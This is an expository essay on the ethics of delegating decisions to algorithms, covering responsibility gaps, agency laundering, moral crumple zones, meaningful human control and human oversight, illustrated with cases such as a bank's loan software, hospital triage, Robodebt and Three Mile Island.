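For centuries, people have let courts settle their disputes and surgeons decide where to cut, without obvious decline. Even when people do lose a skill, the loss isn't always serious. Many adults who use calculators are rusty at long division, but they still decide what to calculate and can often tell when an answer is absurd.

Danaher can reply that he worries about machines taking over nearly everything, while a calculator only does sums. Delacroix can add that moral judgement differs from arithmetic because people need it to decide what to delegate and to recognise when the results are wrong. Both replies are reasonable, but anyone who makes them concedes that the usual kind of delegation, in which people hand over one limited task, is mostly harmless.

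Some people may also be glad to escape a distressing choice. Parents whose newborn is dying may want a doctor to decide when to stop treatment. Calling that moral decay would be harsh, because they can love the child and take the decision seriously without wanting to make it themselves.

In the experiments, though, people weren't especially eager to delegate. After trying both delegating and doing the task themselves, 74% of participants in Köbis and colleagues' third experiment said they would rather do it themselves in future. Feier and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gogoll and Uhl, which found that people were strongly averse to giving algorithms tasks that affected other people's money. Both results count against Danaher's picture of people giving in to temptation. But reporting die rolls isn't distressing, so the results are weak evidence of what an exhausted doctor would choose.

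### Telling harmless delegation from harmful

Delegation is safer when the person who delegates could still recognise a bad result. A shopper with a calculator knows that three loaves of bread can't cost £400. Danaher's welfare official has no such check if he never sees the applicant's circumstances, and he could approve wrong refusals for years without learning anything from them. Delacroix would design decision-support systems to occasionally interrupt this kind of habit. For example, an official's software might sometimes show him the whole file and prompt him to decide before showing its own decision.

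The die-roll experiments also suggest that people behave better when they have to say explicitly what they want. A landlord who must type "reject applicants with children" may hesitate, but one who only asks software to maximise rent can get the same result without thinking about it. A human letting agent might refuse the first request, and might also notice that the second was excluding families.

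Finally, it matters how much else people still decide and whether they could take the task back. A nurse who no longer decides the order in which patients are seen, but spends that time talking to frightened relatives, arguably has more chances to use moral judgement. If she only gets more screens to confirm, Danaher's description fits her much better. Her hospital could check whether she can still rank patients herself by giving her past cases without the software's ranking and comparing her order with that of experienced colleagues.

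## Who is responsible when the machine decides?

Berber expects people to disown responsibility for what machines decide. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether people would be right to do so. In her example, a banker refuses a loan on an algorithm's advice. Suppose the applicant is a florist who wants to buy a delivery van. The bank's software, trained on thousands of past loans to predict which customers repay, gives the florist a low score. The banker can't tell why, but follows the advice. The florist would in fact have repaid the loan in full, and without the van she loses her biggest customer.

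### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that in some cases of this kind it would be unfair to hold anybody responsible. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she has enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over what certain learning machines do.
3. So nobody is responsible for the harm these machines cause.

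The conclusion also assumes that the machine can't be responsible itself, which few philosophers dispute for the machines that exist today.

Matthias says a person has control when she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between suitable alternatives. He thinks people already apply this rule to ordinary machines and tools. Someone who burns down her house with a candle is responsible, because everybody knows candles can start fires. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion. Nobody is responsible if a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay. People call that an accident, and society bears the cost.

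A learning machine is different because no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift in an office tower that adjusts itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The delay also wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to improve. Matthias thinks people won't give up such machines, so they have to find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

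### Does responsibility require control?

Some version of the first premise must be true, since it would be absurd to blame the banker for an earthquake. Matthias requires that a responsible person had alternatives, but in Frankfurt's story Jones had none and still seems guilty. Matthias could drop that requirement, because his argument depends mostly on what people can know and predict.

It is harder to say what a person must control to be responsible for a harm. A drunk driver may have no control over his car when it crashes, but people blame him because he could have decided not to drink. *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (Oimann and Tollon, 2025) describes a similar argument by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich about a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. He thinks the commander can be responsible for a harm she couldn't control, because she controlled the risk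 of it.

A bank has this kind of control. Suppose it refuses 2,000 applicants a year and its own tests suggest that 5% of the refusals are mistakes. In January it can already predict that it will wrongly refuse about 100 people that year, although it doesn't know which ones.

Matthias anticipates this reply. He says that even if 97% of lifts run almost perfectly, that doesn't guarantee against errors, so the statistic doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But people hold each other responsible for risks all the time without any guarantee. A surgeon may know that one patient in a hundred will suffer a serious complication without knowing which one, and she still has to be able to justify operating. The premise is plausible if responsibility requires only control over the risk, but then it no longer excuses the bank.

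### Does anybody control a learning machine?

Matthias ranks types of software by how much control the programmer keeps. The programmer writes every instruction in a conventional program, and can look up and correct a rule in a rule-based system. A neural network stores what it has learned in a large set of numbers that nobody can read directly, though people can still test its behavior after training. Control is weakest when a system keeps learning while in use, because test results soon go out of date.

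So it matters whether the bank's software is still learning. If the bank trains it once and freezes it, staff can test it on old applications, check whether it underrates people with seasonal incomes, and correct it before it affects any customer. If it retrains itself every night, they have to keep testing it. The bank could also choose a simpler system whose rules its staff can read. Matthias argues that simple programs can't handle tasks such as exploring planets or controlling traffic, but they may still work for judging loans, and a bank that could have used one but didn't has chosen to have less control.

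Matthias's own examples also leave people with more control than he admits. In one, software looks for lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant accepting more false alarms. Matthias says the programmer isn't responsible for the false alarms if the machine's limits are known beforehand, because she did the best she could. She may deserve no blame, but she decided which mistake patients would suffer more often, and somebody who receives a false diagnosis could reasonably ask her to defend that decision.

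Matthias rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because the machine is meant for places that have no expert. But at the bank, a banker decides whether to refuse the florist, so she escapes responsibility only if she has no real way to judge the software's advice. This could happen because the software gives no reasons or because her manager allows her only two minutes per application, both of which the bank could change.

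### Tracing responsibility back

That suggests the most common reply to Matthias, that responsibility traces back to the people who chose to delegate. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) applies this reply to the hardest cases. In one example, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and that adapt to each person's preferences. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while somebody is mowing the lawn outside. The combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders and wrists.

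Porter accepts that people may lack both control and knowledge in cases like this. But she separates two questions that Matthias treats as one: whether a harm is attributable to someone, so that it makes sense to judge that person's conduct, and whether that person deserves blame for it. Porter would attribute Tom's injury to the person who put the robot to work in the home and to the people who designed it and approved it for lifting residents. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they considered only how likely and severe the harm was and ignored other moral values, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify the risk.

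On this account, the bank's managers and the software's developers have to answer for what happened to the florist. They might escape blame if the software refuses fewer good customers than bankers did, but less easily if its only benefit was to save wages. The banker's responsibility is less clear, because head office may have told her to use the software, in which case she had little choice about delegating the decision.

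The comparison with the drunk driver is imperfect, though, because everybody knows that drinking causes crashes, but a careful designer might not have foreseen the lawnmower. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a decision to delegate can be fully justified even when the machine's decision turns out badly. Porter can agree, because on her account a harm can be attributable to people who don't deserve blame for it. Tracing a harm back therefore nearly always finds somebody who should answer for it, though not always somebody who is to blame. Some philosophers build on this idea by requiring designers to make sure in advance that responsibility can be traced to a suitable person.

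### An older dispute about blame

Oimann and Tollon think the debate has made little progress because it repeats a dispute that began long before learning machines. Philosophers once commonly assumed that facts about a person, such as whether she could have acted differently, settle whether she is responsible, and that others should blame her only if she is. In 1962 the British philosopher Peter Strawson reversed this order by starting with what he called reactive attitudes, such as the resentment or gratitude people feel when somebody treats them badly or well. On this view, people are responsible because others hold them responsible, as long as it is fitting to do so.

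The florist resents the bank. If responsibility requires control, and nobody controlled the decision, then there is nobody she can properly resent. But if Strawson is right, and it is fitting to expect banks to answer for their software, then the bank is responsible, and it matters much less whether anyone could have predicted her score.

Oimann and Tollon review seven writers on responsibility for machines and find that those who believe in a responsibility gap start from capacities such as control, and none starts from people's practices. Their sorting is rough, since they count Danaher as a sceptic because of an older paper, although he later argued that some gaps exist and are welcome. But they do explain why the two sides often fail to address each other's arguments.

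Strawson's approach doesn't remove the responsibility gap so easily. If most people began to blame three-year-olds as they blame adults, they would be mistaken, because the children still wouldn't be responsible. A follower of Strawson can say that blaming a small child isn't fitting, but she then has to explain why it is fitting to resent a bank for a mistake it couldn't foresee. That is hard to do without considering what the bank knew and could have done. Oimann and Tollon take no side on whether the gap exists.

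### Too many hands

It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible for a harm because too many people contributed to it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and it can arise without machine learning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Over two years in the 1980s, it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. The software contained errors, but the manufacturer had also tested it badly, exaggerated its reliability and failed to follow up reports of accidents. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she had learned to ignore them. The investigators found it hard to blame any single person, because each failure might have been harmless without the others.

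The florist's refusal could have a similar history. Perhaps a data company supplied an outdated address, a developer left seasonal businesses out of the tests, a risk manager set the cut-off too high, and a branch manager gave the banker too little time. None of them alone caused the refusal, but all of them could have done better. This differs from the case Matthias describes, where everybody acts properly and harm still follows. With many hands, several people are responsible, and the difficulty is working out how much responsibility each one bears.

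Investigators can often work out which individuals were responsible if they have enough time and power. Australia's anti-corruption commission, for example, found that some of the officials it investigated had misled others over Robodebt, and it cleared the rest. An organisation can also be responsible as a whole. The florist dealt with the bank, not with the developer or the risk manager, so the bank can't excuse itself by saying that each of its staff made only a small mistake.

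### Hiding behind the system

Sometimes people who are responsible for a decision make that hard for others to see. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, call this agency laundering, by analogy with money laundering. In their first example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to face the colleagues who teach it. He appoints a committee of people he knows will vote to abolish it, and afterwards says that the committee decided.

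In their definition, somebody launders her agency when she meets five conditions:

- She is morally responsible for some area of decisions.
- She makes sure that something else, such as a committee or a computer program, helps to cause what happens there.
- She presents it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable.
- In doing so she obscures her own part in causing the result.
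- As a result, she fails to account properly for what happened.

The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the department head had appointed the committee because he believes colleagues should decide together, he would have to explain only why he appointed it, even if he could guess how it would vote.

Rubel and colleagues describe a case in Houston, where the school district used software called EVAAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. EVAAS estimates teachers' performance from their students' test scores. The district defended it as a reliable measure of students' progress, but students can make little progress for reasons unrelated to their teacher. In 2014 the American Statistical Association reported that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on test scores. The district therefore told teachers they were being dismissed for teaching badly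 when their EVAAS scores were poor evidence of that. Teachers also had no practical way to check their EVAAS scores, because recalculating one meant recalculating all of them.

Houston is a less clear case than the committee, because the district never concealed that it had chosen the software. But it did obscure its decision to measure teaching quality by students' progress. That is a choice about what to value in a teacher, and accurate arithmetic could not justify it.

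Rubel and colleagues contrast Houston with the Wisconsin case of a man named Loomis. The judge who sentenced him had seen a score from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it, but ruled that courts may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long. A judge in Wisconsin therefore can't justify a sentence to a defendant by citing the program. The safeguard is imperfect because a judge who has seen a high score may easily think of other reasons that support it. Rubel and colleagues acknowledge this, but they think the ruling leaves responsibility firmly with the judge.

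They also point out that talking about a responsibility gap can itself be laundering. A toy company might sell a learning robot without testing whether it could knock over a toddler, then say after an accident that nobody can predict what such robots learn. Even if that were true, the company chose to sell the robot. Similarly, the florist's bank may truthfully say that nobody knows why she got a low score, but it still has to explain why it relies on such scores.

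### Blaming the nearest person

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. The human operator of a complex automated system may take the blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off a supply of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and water drained away. Faced with a mass of alarms, the operators thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium in the core melted. Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* reported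 on its front page that the accident was mainly due to human error.

The operators' mistake was easier to understand from inside the control room. No instrument showed them the level of the cooling water directly, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor for repairs. To save time and money, they had also told staff to cut corners when testing valves, and somebody had left important valves closed after a test two days earlier.

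The operators did make the accident much worse, so they were not mere scapegoats. Elish accepts this but objects that people concentrated on the last mistake and overlooked the designers and managers who had made it likely. Even the presidential commission, which criticised the plant's management and design, wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

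Operators don't always get the blame. Newspapers blamed the computer for the Therac-25 overdoses. Elish suggests this was partly because the story came out nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already found the fault, and partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. She expects crumple zones to form mostly right after a dramatic accident, when the public wants an explanation and the operator is the most visible person.

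The florist's banker could easily end up in this position. If a newspaper discovers that the software turns down good customers, the bank can point out that a banker approved each refusal. Rubel and colleagues note that a human in the loop can be a means of laundering, just as a machine can. A bank could even use both, telling customers that the computer decided and the newspaper that the banker did.

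### Are some gaps welcome?

Danaher thinks the gap is sometimes an advantage, although he worries that machines will make people passive. His argument concerns tragic choices, in which meeting one moral claim means failing another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it must leave one of them without help. Even if she chooses as well as anybody could, she may feel guilty for years, and other people may blame her.

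Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, they can make it and live with it, or they can pass it to somebody else. Passing it on usually just moves the burden. Social media companies, for example, protect their users by paying moderators to look at horrifying material all day. But current machines don't suffer over the choices they make, so if people let a machine choose and accept that nobody is responsible for the result, the burden goes away. Danaher limits this argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust.

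The florist would have repaid her loan, so there was a right answer and the bank got it wrong, which means this wasn't a tragic choice. A charity with one emergency grant and two equally desperate families faces something closer to what Danaher has in mind.

Even there, a machine may not remove the burden. If the families' claims are equal, the charity could draw lots, and everyone would understand how it had decided. Danaher replies that many choices, such as how to divide a budget between hospitals, require somebody to weigh a lot of considerations. But people would still have to decide what the machine should give weight to, or choose the examples it learns from, and those decisions can be just as painful. Danaher admits that spelling out the trade-offs may increase the burden, and suggests that designers could sometimes leave it unclear how a system balances different values. This may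 spare the people who run the system, but it does so by keeping the losing family from finding out why it lost.

Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that being responsible for wrongdoing is bad for a person, even if nobody finds out and she never regrets it. Their argument doesn't depend on tragic choices or on how anyone feels. If your daughter and another girl were in hospital with equally bad injuries after one attacked the other, who only defended herself, you would hope that your daughter wasn't the attacker, even if you knew that nobody would ever learn the truth. The same reasoning applies when a government chooses whether officials or a computer system should decide on benefits. If both would make the same number and kind of mistakes, some applicants will wrongly go without money either way, but if officials decide, some of them will also be guilty of wronging those applicants.

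One objection is that officials would also lose the chance to be responsible for doing right. Munch and colleagues answer by comparing two people. One handles two job applications correctly. The other handles three correctly and rejects a fourth candidate out of racial prejudice. If a right decision counted for +10 and a wrong one for −10, both would score 20, but most of us would much rather be the first person. They conclude that avoiding wrongdoing can matter more than getting credit for doing right.

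The example works because racism is such a serious wrong. A tired official who misreads a payslip has made a mistake, but her life hardly seems worse for it in the way the attacker's does. The argument is therefore strongest for cruel or prejudiced officials, but the harm they do to applicants is a much more obvious reason to replace them. Munch and colleagues claim only that there is some reason to welcome a gap, and they accept that other reasons may outweigh it.

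The most serious of those other reasons is that the people harmed may have nobody to answer them. A woman whose benefits stop by mistake wants to know why and wants somebody to put it right. It is little comfort to her that no official feels guilty. She did nothing to deserve the loss, whereas the official took on a job that involves difficult decisions. If a gap meant that nobody owed her anything, it would be hard to justify just to spare the official guilt.

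### Blame, explanation and compensation

Someone who is harmed may want another person to accept blame, explain what happened or pay for it, and these demands depend on different things. Danaher cites a 2020 report by experts advising the European Commission. The report treats having no one to blame, no one to give a public account and no one to pay damages as separate responsibility gaps.

| What the florist could ask for | When somebody owes it to her | Who might owe it |
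|---|---|---|
| An admission of blame | Somebody did wrong, for instance by ignoring a failed test | The risk manager, or possibly nobody |
| An explanation | Somebody's role includes answering for the decision | The bank, through a member of staff |
| Compensation | A law, a contract or an insurance scheme assigns the cost | The bank or its insurer |

Matthias's argument about control applies mainly to blame. It is unfair to condemn someone for what she couldn't foresee or prevent, but it is fair to ask her employer to explain how it chose its software. A new manager can give that explanation even if she joined the bank after the florist was turned down. People can also be compensated without anyone being at fault. Matthias mentions that insurance and taxation spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, although he generally treats moral responsibility and legal liability together.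 Danaher suggests public insurance funds for people harmed when a machine makes a tragic choice.

The Royal Commission gave Robodebt's victims an explanation, and the anti-corruption commission dealt with individual misconduct. The court settlement provides money without anyone having to identify the official at fault for each debt.

Money can't replace an explanation, though. An insurance fund could pay the florist for her lost customer while the software went on to refuse the next florist. If every bank paid the same amount into the fund, a careless bank would have little reason to improve. Explanations help prevent this, because somebody who has to say why the software refused a good customer may discover that it underrates seasonal businesses. But the bank has to keep the necessary records and give somebody that job before anything goes wrong.

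It also helps if somebody can make the bank do so. Almost twenty years after his article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". In those cases, everyone may know who should answer, but making them do it is difficult.

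## What would make human control meaningful?

Suppose somebody's job is to press a button whenever a light goes on. Nothing happens until she presses it, so she is in the loop, but she doesn't know what the light means and can't tell when she shouldn't press. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes this example from the debate about autonomous weapons. The banker who turned down the florist has little more control if she gets two minutes for each application and a score she can't explain.

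The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 responded to a government promise that weapons would always be under human control. The group pointed out that the promise ruled out very little, because somebody sets the limits of the mission even for a fully autonomous weapon. It wanted each individual attack to have an operator who knows enough about the target and the likely effects, who must take a positive action to start the attack, and it wanted people to be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing, Article 36 (2015) added that control must be more than pressing a button in response to a computer prompt.

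Others took up the phrase but often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that this left unclear whether they meant control over each attack, the weapon's critical functions or the weapon as a whole. The same question comes up in a hospital where software decides the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. Staff could try to control each patient's place in the queue or the software itself.

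### What is the human there for?

Crootof and colleagues complain that lawmakers often put a human in the loop without deciding what she should do there. They list nine roles, which might look like this in the emergency department:

| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and results that don't suit the circumstances | A nurse moves up a bleeding patient who refuses blood transfusions |
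| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | She ranks patients herself when the network goes down |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for decisions | She tells a patient why others went first |
| Dignitary | Treat people as more than data | She listens to each patient |
| Accountability | Answer for the result, or take the blame | A doctor signs off the order |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | The hospital's website names a supervisor |
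| Friction | Slow the system down | Nobody goes home until a nurse agrees |
| Warm body | Protect a human job | A union agreement keeps a nurse at the desk |
| Interface | Help people use the system | A receptionist types in the symptoms |

These roles require different powers. The nurse can correct errors only if she can change the order. To explain the order, she needs to know how the software arrived at it, but she doesn't need the power to change it. She can take the blame without that knowledge or power, as long as she is present.

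One nurse can rarely do all of this well. Spending ten minutes listening to each patient leaves her less time to look for mistakes in the queue. If her job is to slow the software down, she will also annoy a manager who bought it to save time. A hospital may reasonably accept a slightly less accurate queue so that patients feel respected, but it should know that it is making that trade.

People also disguise one reason for keeping a human involved as another. Crootof and colleagues expect professionals who want to protect their jobs to argue that they are needed to catch errors. But if the concern is errors, better software might prevent more of them. Explanations can also mislead. A nurse who can't see why the software put a patient last may offer a plausible reason of her own, and the patient may find the decision more acceptable even though the reason is false.

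### Guidance control

The list helps a hospital decide which powers to give the nurse, but it doesn't explain when anybody is in control of the software. To answer that question, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven draw on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who asked in 1998 what kind of control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them.

Guidance control, as Fischer and Ravizza call it, has two parts. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, which means that in a fairly wide range of situations, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and do so. The process must also be the person's own.

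A man with agoraphobia may see somebody hurt in the street and know he ought to help, but be unable to leave his house. His fear keeps him indoors however good the reasons for going out, so he lacks guidance control. A brainwashed woman might respond to reasons quite well, but the process that produces her choices isn't her own. People make such a process their own partly by accepting that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those choices. Somebody who decides an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because she knew she was leaving the matter to chance.

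Guidance control doesn't require that the person could have acted differently, so Jones can have it in Frankfurt's story even though he had no alternative.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act. They adapt the two parts of guidance control into conditions a system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

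The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of human beings and to the facts on which those reasons depend. A system that gives the right answer must also be able to give a different one when the facts are different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves were standing in snow, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

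Robodebt had a similar defect, because its averages didn't respond to when people had earned their money, which was what mattered in law.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold her responsible for those effects. This is more demanding than Porter's method of tracing a harm back to somebody afterwards, because the person has to be in place beforehand, when she can still prevent the harm.

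In the hospital, the staff want the sickest patients to go first. To track that reason, the software should move a patient up if her oxygen level drops while she is waiting, and leave her where she is if only her address changes. Tracing might depend on a medical director who knows which illnesses the software tends to miss and accepts that she will have to answer for it.

A hospital can pass the tracking test and fail the tracing test. Suppose its software ranks adults well, and the hospital has always sent babies elsewhere. The engineers know the software doesn't work for babies, but they assume doctors will take care of that. The director accepts responsibility for the software but believes it works for everybody. The software tracks the right reasons for the patients the hospital has, but tracing fails because nobody both knows the software's limits and feels responsible for it. If the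 hospital starts admitting babies, nobody is ready to stop the software from ranking them.

At another hospital, the director knows that the software gives too much weight to arriving by ambulance. She has warned her staff, accepts that families may blame her, and has asked for a correction that will take six months. Meanwhile, a man with a burst appendix, driven in by his wife, waits behind a patient with a sprained ankle who came by ambulance. Tracing succeeds here because the director understands the problem and will answer for it, but tracking fails because the order of patients doesn't respond to how ill they are.

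### Control without approval

Neither condition requires a human to approve each decision. On this point, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Article 36, which wanted a human action to start every attack. Another scholar, Roorda, proposed that commanders can control an autonomous weapon by following proper targeting procedures before they launch it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can control something from a distance and well in advance. But they doubt that existing procedures ensure that commanders understand the weapon, and they thought the robots of 2018 couldn't track the reasons that the laws of war require.

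The hospital's software could therefore reorder the queue all night without anybody approving the changes and still be under meaningful human control. The staff can make this control easier to achieve by limiting the situations the software has to handle, for example by sending all babies straight to a nurse. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes where driverless cars can't cope with cyclists.

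Conversely, software can be out of control even though a human approves everything it does, if nobody understands it. A nurse might approve all 200 rankings in a night while seeing only a name and a number for each patient. If the software began ranking patients by hair colour, she would approve those rankings too.

This partly weakens Berber's dilemma, because people can hand over single decisions to a machine while keeping control of it and responsibility for it. But tracing needs just one suitable person, so a hospital could satisfy both conditions with one well-informed director and forty nurses who follow every instruction on the screen. The director would still be acting as a moral agent, but the nurses might be turning into the passive people Danaher describes, and a patient might still have nobody at the desk who could change her place in the queue.

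### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open whose reasons a system should track. They say it need not respond to its operator's reasons, as long as it responds well enough to those of somebody else involved, such as its designers or the lawmakers who regulate it. The reasons can even be bad. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, and it does what she wants, they count it as under her control and hold her responsible for the crime. By the same logic, a hospital that secretly programmed its software to favour patients with private insurance would be in control of it.

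Veluwenkamp (2022) thinks this confuses two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is whatever moves somebody to act, while a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of the act. Someone who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory depends on them. A drug addict has a powerful motivating reason to take the drug, but he lacks control because he can't respond to the normative reasons for stopping.

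On Veluwenkamp's reading, the software that favours insured patients would fail the tracking condition. But his reading makes it hard to assign responsibility. According to classical utilitarianism and many similar theories, a good reason for one person is a good reason for everybody. If so, the reason to treat the sickest first is equally a reason for the nurse, the director and the engineer. We then can't determine which of them is responsible when something goes wrong just by knowing that the software tracks that reason.

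Veluwenkamp's preferred solution is to use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to check whether the system responds to the right reasons. This division is sensible. In the insurance case, it leads to the natural verdict that the software responds to the wrong reasons and the people who knowingly set it up that way are to blame.

Still, people sometimes want a machine to follow their instructions even when their reasons are bad. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a gambler who tells his driverless car to take him to a casino, where he plans to bet his child's college fund. Many people would object if the car didn't go, even though the bet is a terrible idea. But the car shouldn't run over a neighbour's flower bed, even if he tells it to. Somebody has to decide which bad choices a machine should leave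 to its user, and the tracking condition doesn't settle that.

### When the reasons don't settle it

Kozlovski mainly objects that reasons often fail to pick out one best choice. For example, doctors might consider two patients equally urgent: a man in great pain from a kidney stone and a woman with dementia who grows more frightened the longer she waits. Neither clearly has the stronger claim. Their claims don't seem exactly equal either, because then any small advantage, such as the man having arrived a minute earlier, would decide the matter, and it doesn't.

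The software still has to put one of them first. Its designers can give numerical weights to pain and fear, but Kozlovski points out that there may be no common unit for comparing them. The result looks like a calculation, but it depends on the weights the designers chose.

Tracing also becomes harder, because the person responsible may be unable to explain the decision properly. "He was in pain" is a reason to see the man soon, but it doesn't explain why he should go before the woman. Kozlovski describes a doctor who follows a system's advice to give an organ to one patient instead of another. If there were good reasons to choose either patient, she can't justify the choice by mentioning the first patient's age. She needs to know what trade-offs the designers built into the system. Some theorists think the system should make no recommendation in such cases, but the system wouldn't be much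 use if these cases are common.

People face the same problem without machines, so this isn't an argument for keeping the nurse. But she might choose the man tonight and the woman tomorrow, whereas the software would apply the same preference to every patient for years. That makes it more important for the hospital to choose the preference openly. It could decide that when two patients are equally urgent, whoever has waited longest goes first. The staff could then honestly tell the woman's daughter that the man's claim wasn't stronger, but that the hospital needed a rule and chose this one.

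### How would anybody check?

In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) writes that meaningful human control still lacks explicit enough guidelines for people who build safety-critical systems. Calvert describes a method for automated driving that scores tracing by estimating how far each person involved can exert meaningful control. Such a score can help engineers compare two designs, but somebody still has to decide how high it should be.

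The hospital could test tracking by running 1,000 old cases through the software twice, changing only whether the patient came by ambulance. If many patients change places, the software is responding to something that shouldn't matter by itself. Staff could then change the oxygen levels, which should make a difference. But this test covers only the facts somebody thinks to change, and the people who trained the wolf program might not have thought of snow.

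To test for tracing, an examiner could ask the director to predict which patients the software will misjudge. It would be harder to find out whether she feels responsible for them or has only signed a form.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a definition of human oversight that is easier to test: people deliberately monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary to reduce its risks. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. The definition is based on discussions at a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany.

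One framework divides human oversight into at least three layers, using the example of software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers look at results from many patients and retrain the software if it is getting worse. In compliance oversight, an officer makes sure the hospital meets its legal and contractual duties. In every layer, the overseers must receive the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and a practical way to do so in the time available.

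Gaube and colleagues tried out a template based on this framework in hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's duties revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template helps people spot gaps in their plans, but the exercise didn't measure whether using the template reduced harm.

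Suppose the triage software alone leaves 30 in every 10,000 patients waiting dangerously long (these numbers are invented). If a nurse reduces this to 18, her oversight is effective by the Dagstuhl definition, even if nobody in the hospital satisfies the tracing condition. If she overrules the software so badly that the number rises to 35, her oversight has failed, however well she understands her responsibility. Unfair treatment is also a harm under this definition, but it is harder to measure than dangerous delays.

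The two approaches would differ most if the software became so good that no human could improve its results. By the Dagstuhl definition, human oversight would then prevent no further harm, and the hospital would have little reason to pay for it. Under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the hospital would still need somebody who understood the software and accepted responsibility for it.

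## Is anyone owed a human decision, and what does the law require?

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that a man loses something if a court lets a computer program sentence him, even if a judge would have given him the same six years in prison.

### Why the right answer might not be enough

Christine Susienka, a philosopher at Sacred Heart University, writes about decision-makers who already have duties to the people they decide about. A doctor has duties to her patients, a judge to defendants, and citizens to one another. Susienka thinks these duties include what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply for being moral agents.

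A judge shows this respect by considering what six years in prison will mean for this particular man, accepting the sentence as her own judgement and telling him so. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. She thinks a program can't do it, because it has no self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. A clerk who only reads out the program's result doesn't do it either. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns who answers for a harm, whereas Susienka thinks something is missing even when the decision is correct.

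Susienka also thinks that having to apply a harsh law to one person after another gives a judge a reason to keep asking whether the law is a good one. If a program applies the law instead, the judge loses that reason, and nobody else has to ask. She fears that citizens who leave such decisions to machines will stop feeling responsible for their society. Like Danaher's forecast of passivity, this is a prediction, and she offers little evidence for it.

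One compromise is to let the program recommend a sentence and the judge overrule it. Susienka doubts that judges would overrule it often, and she thinks the arrangement would still distance them from the defendant. But her own account allows for the compromise. A judge who reads the recommendation, thinks about the defendant's life and agrees can bear the weight of the sentence as well as if the judge had thought of it alone. Susienka's argument therefore counts more against approving recommendations without thought than against taking a machine's advice.

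The argument also counts against some purely human decisions. A magistrate who hears forty cases in a morning and never looks up gives the fortieth defendant little more recognition than a program would. Susienka's defendant needs a person's attention, which is harder for a law to guarantee than having a person sign the decision.

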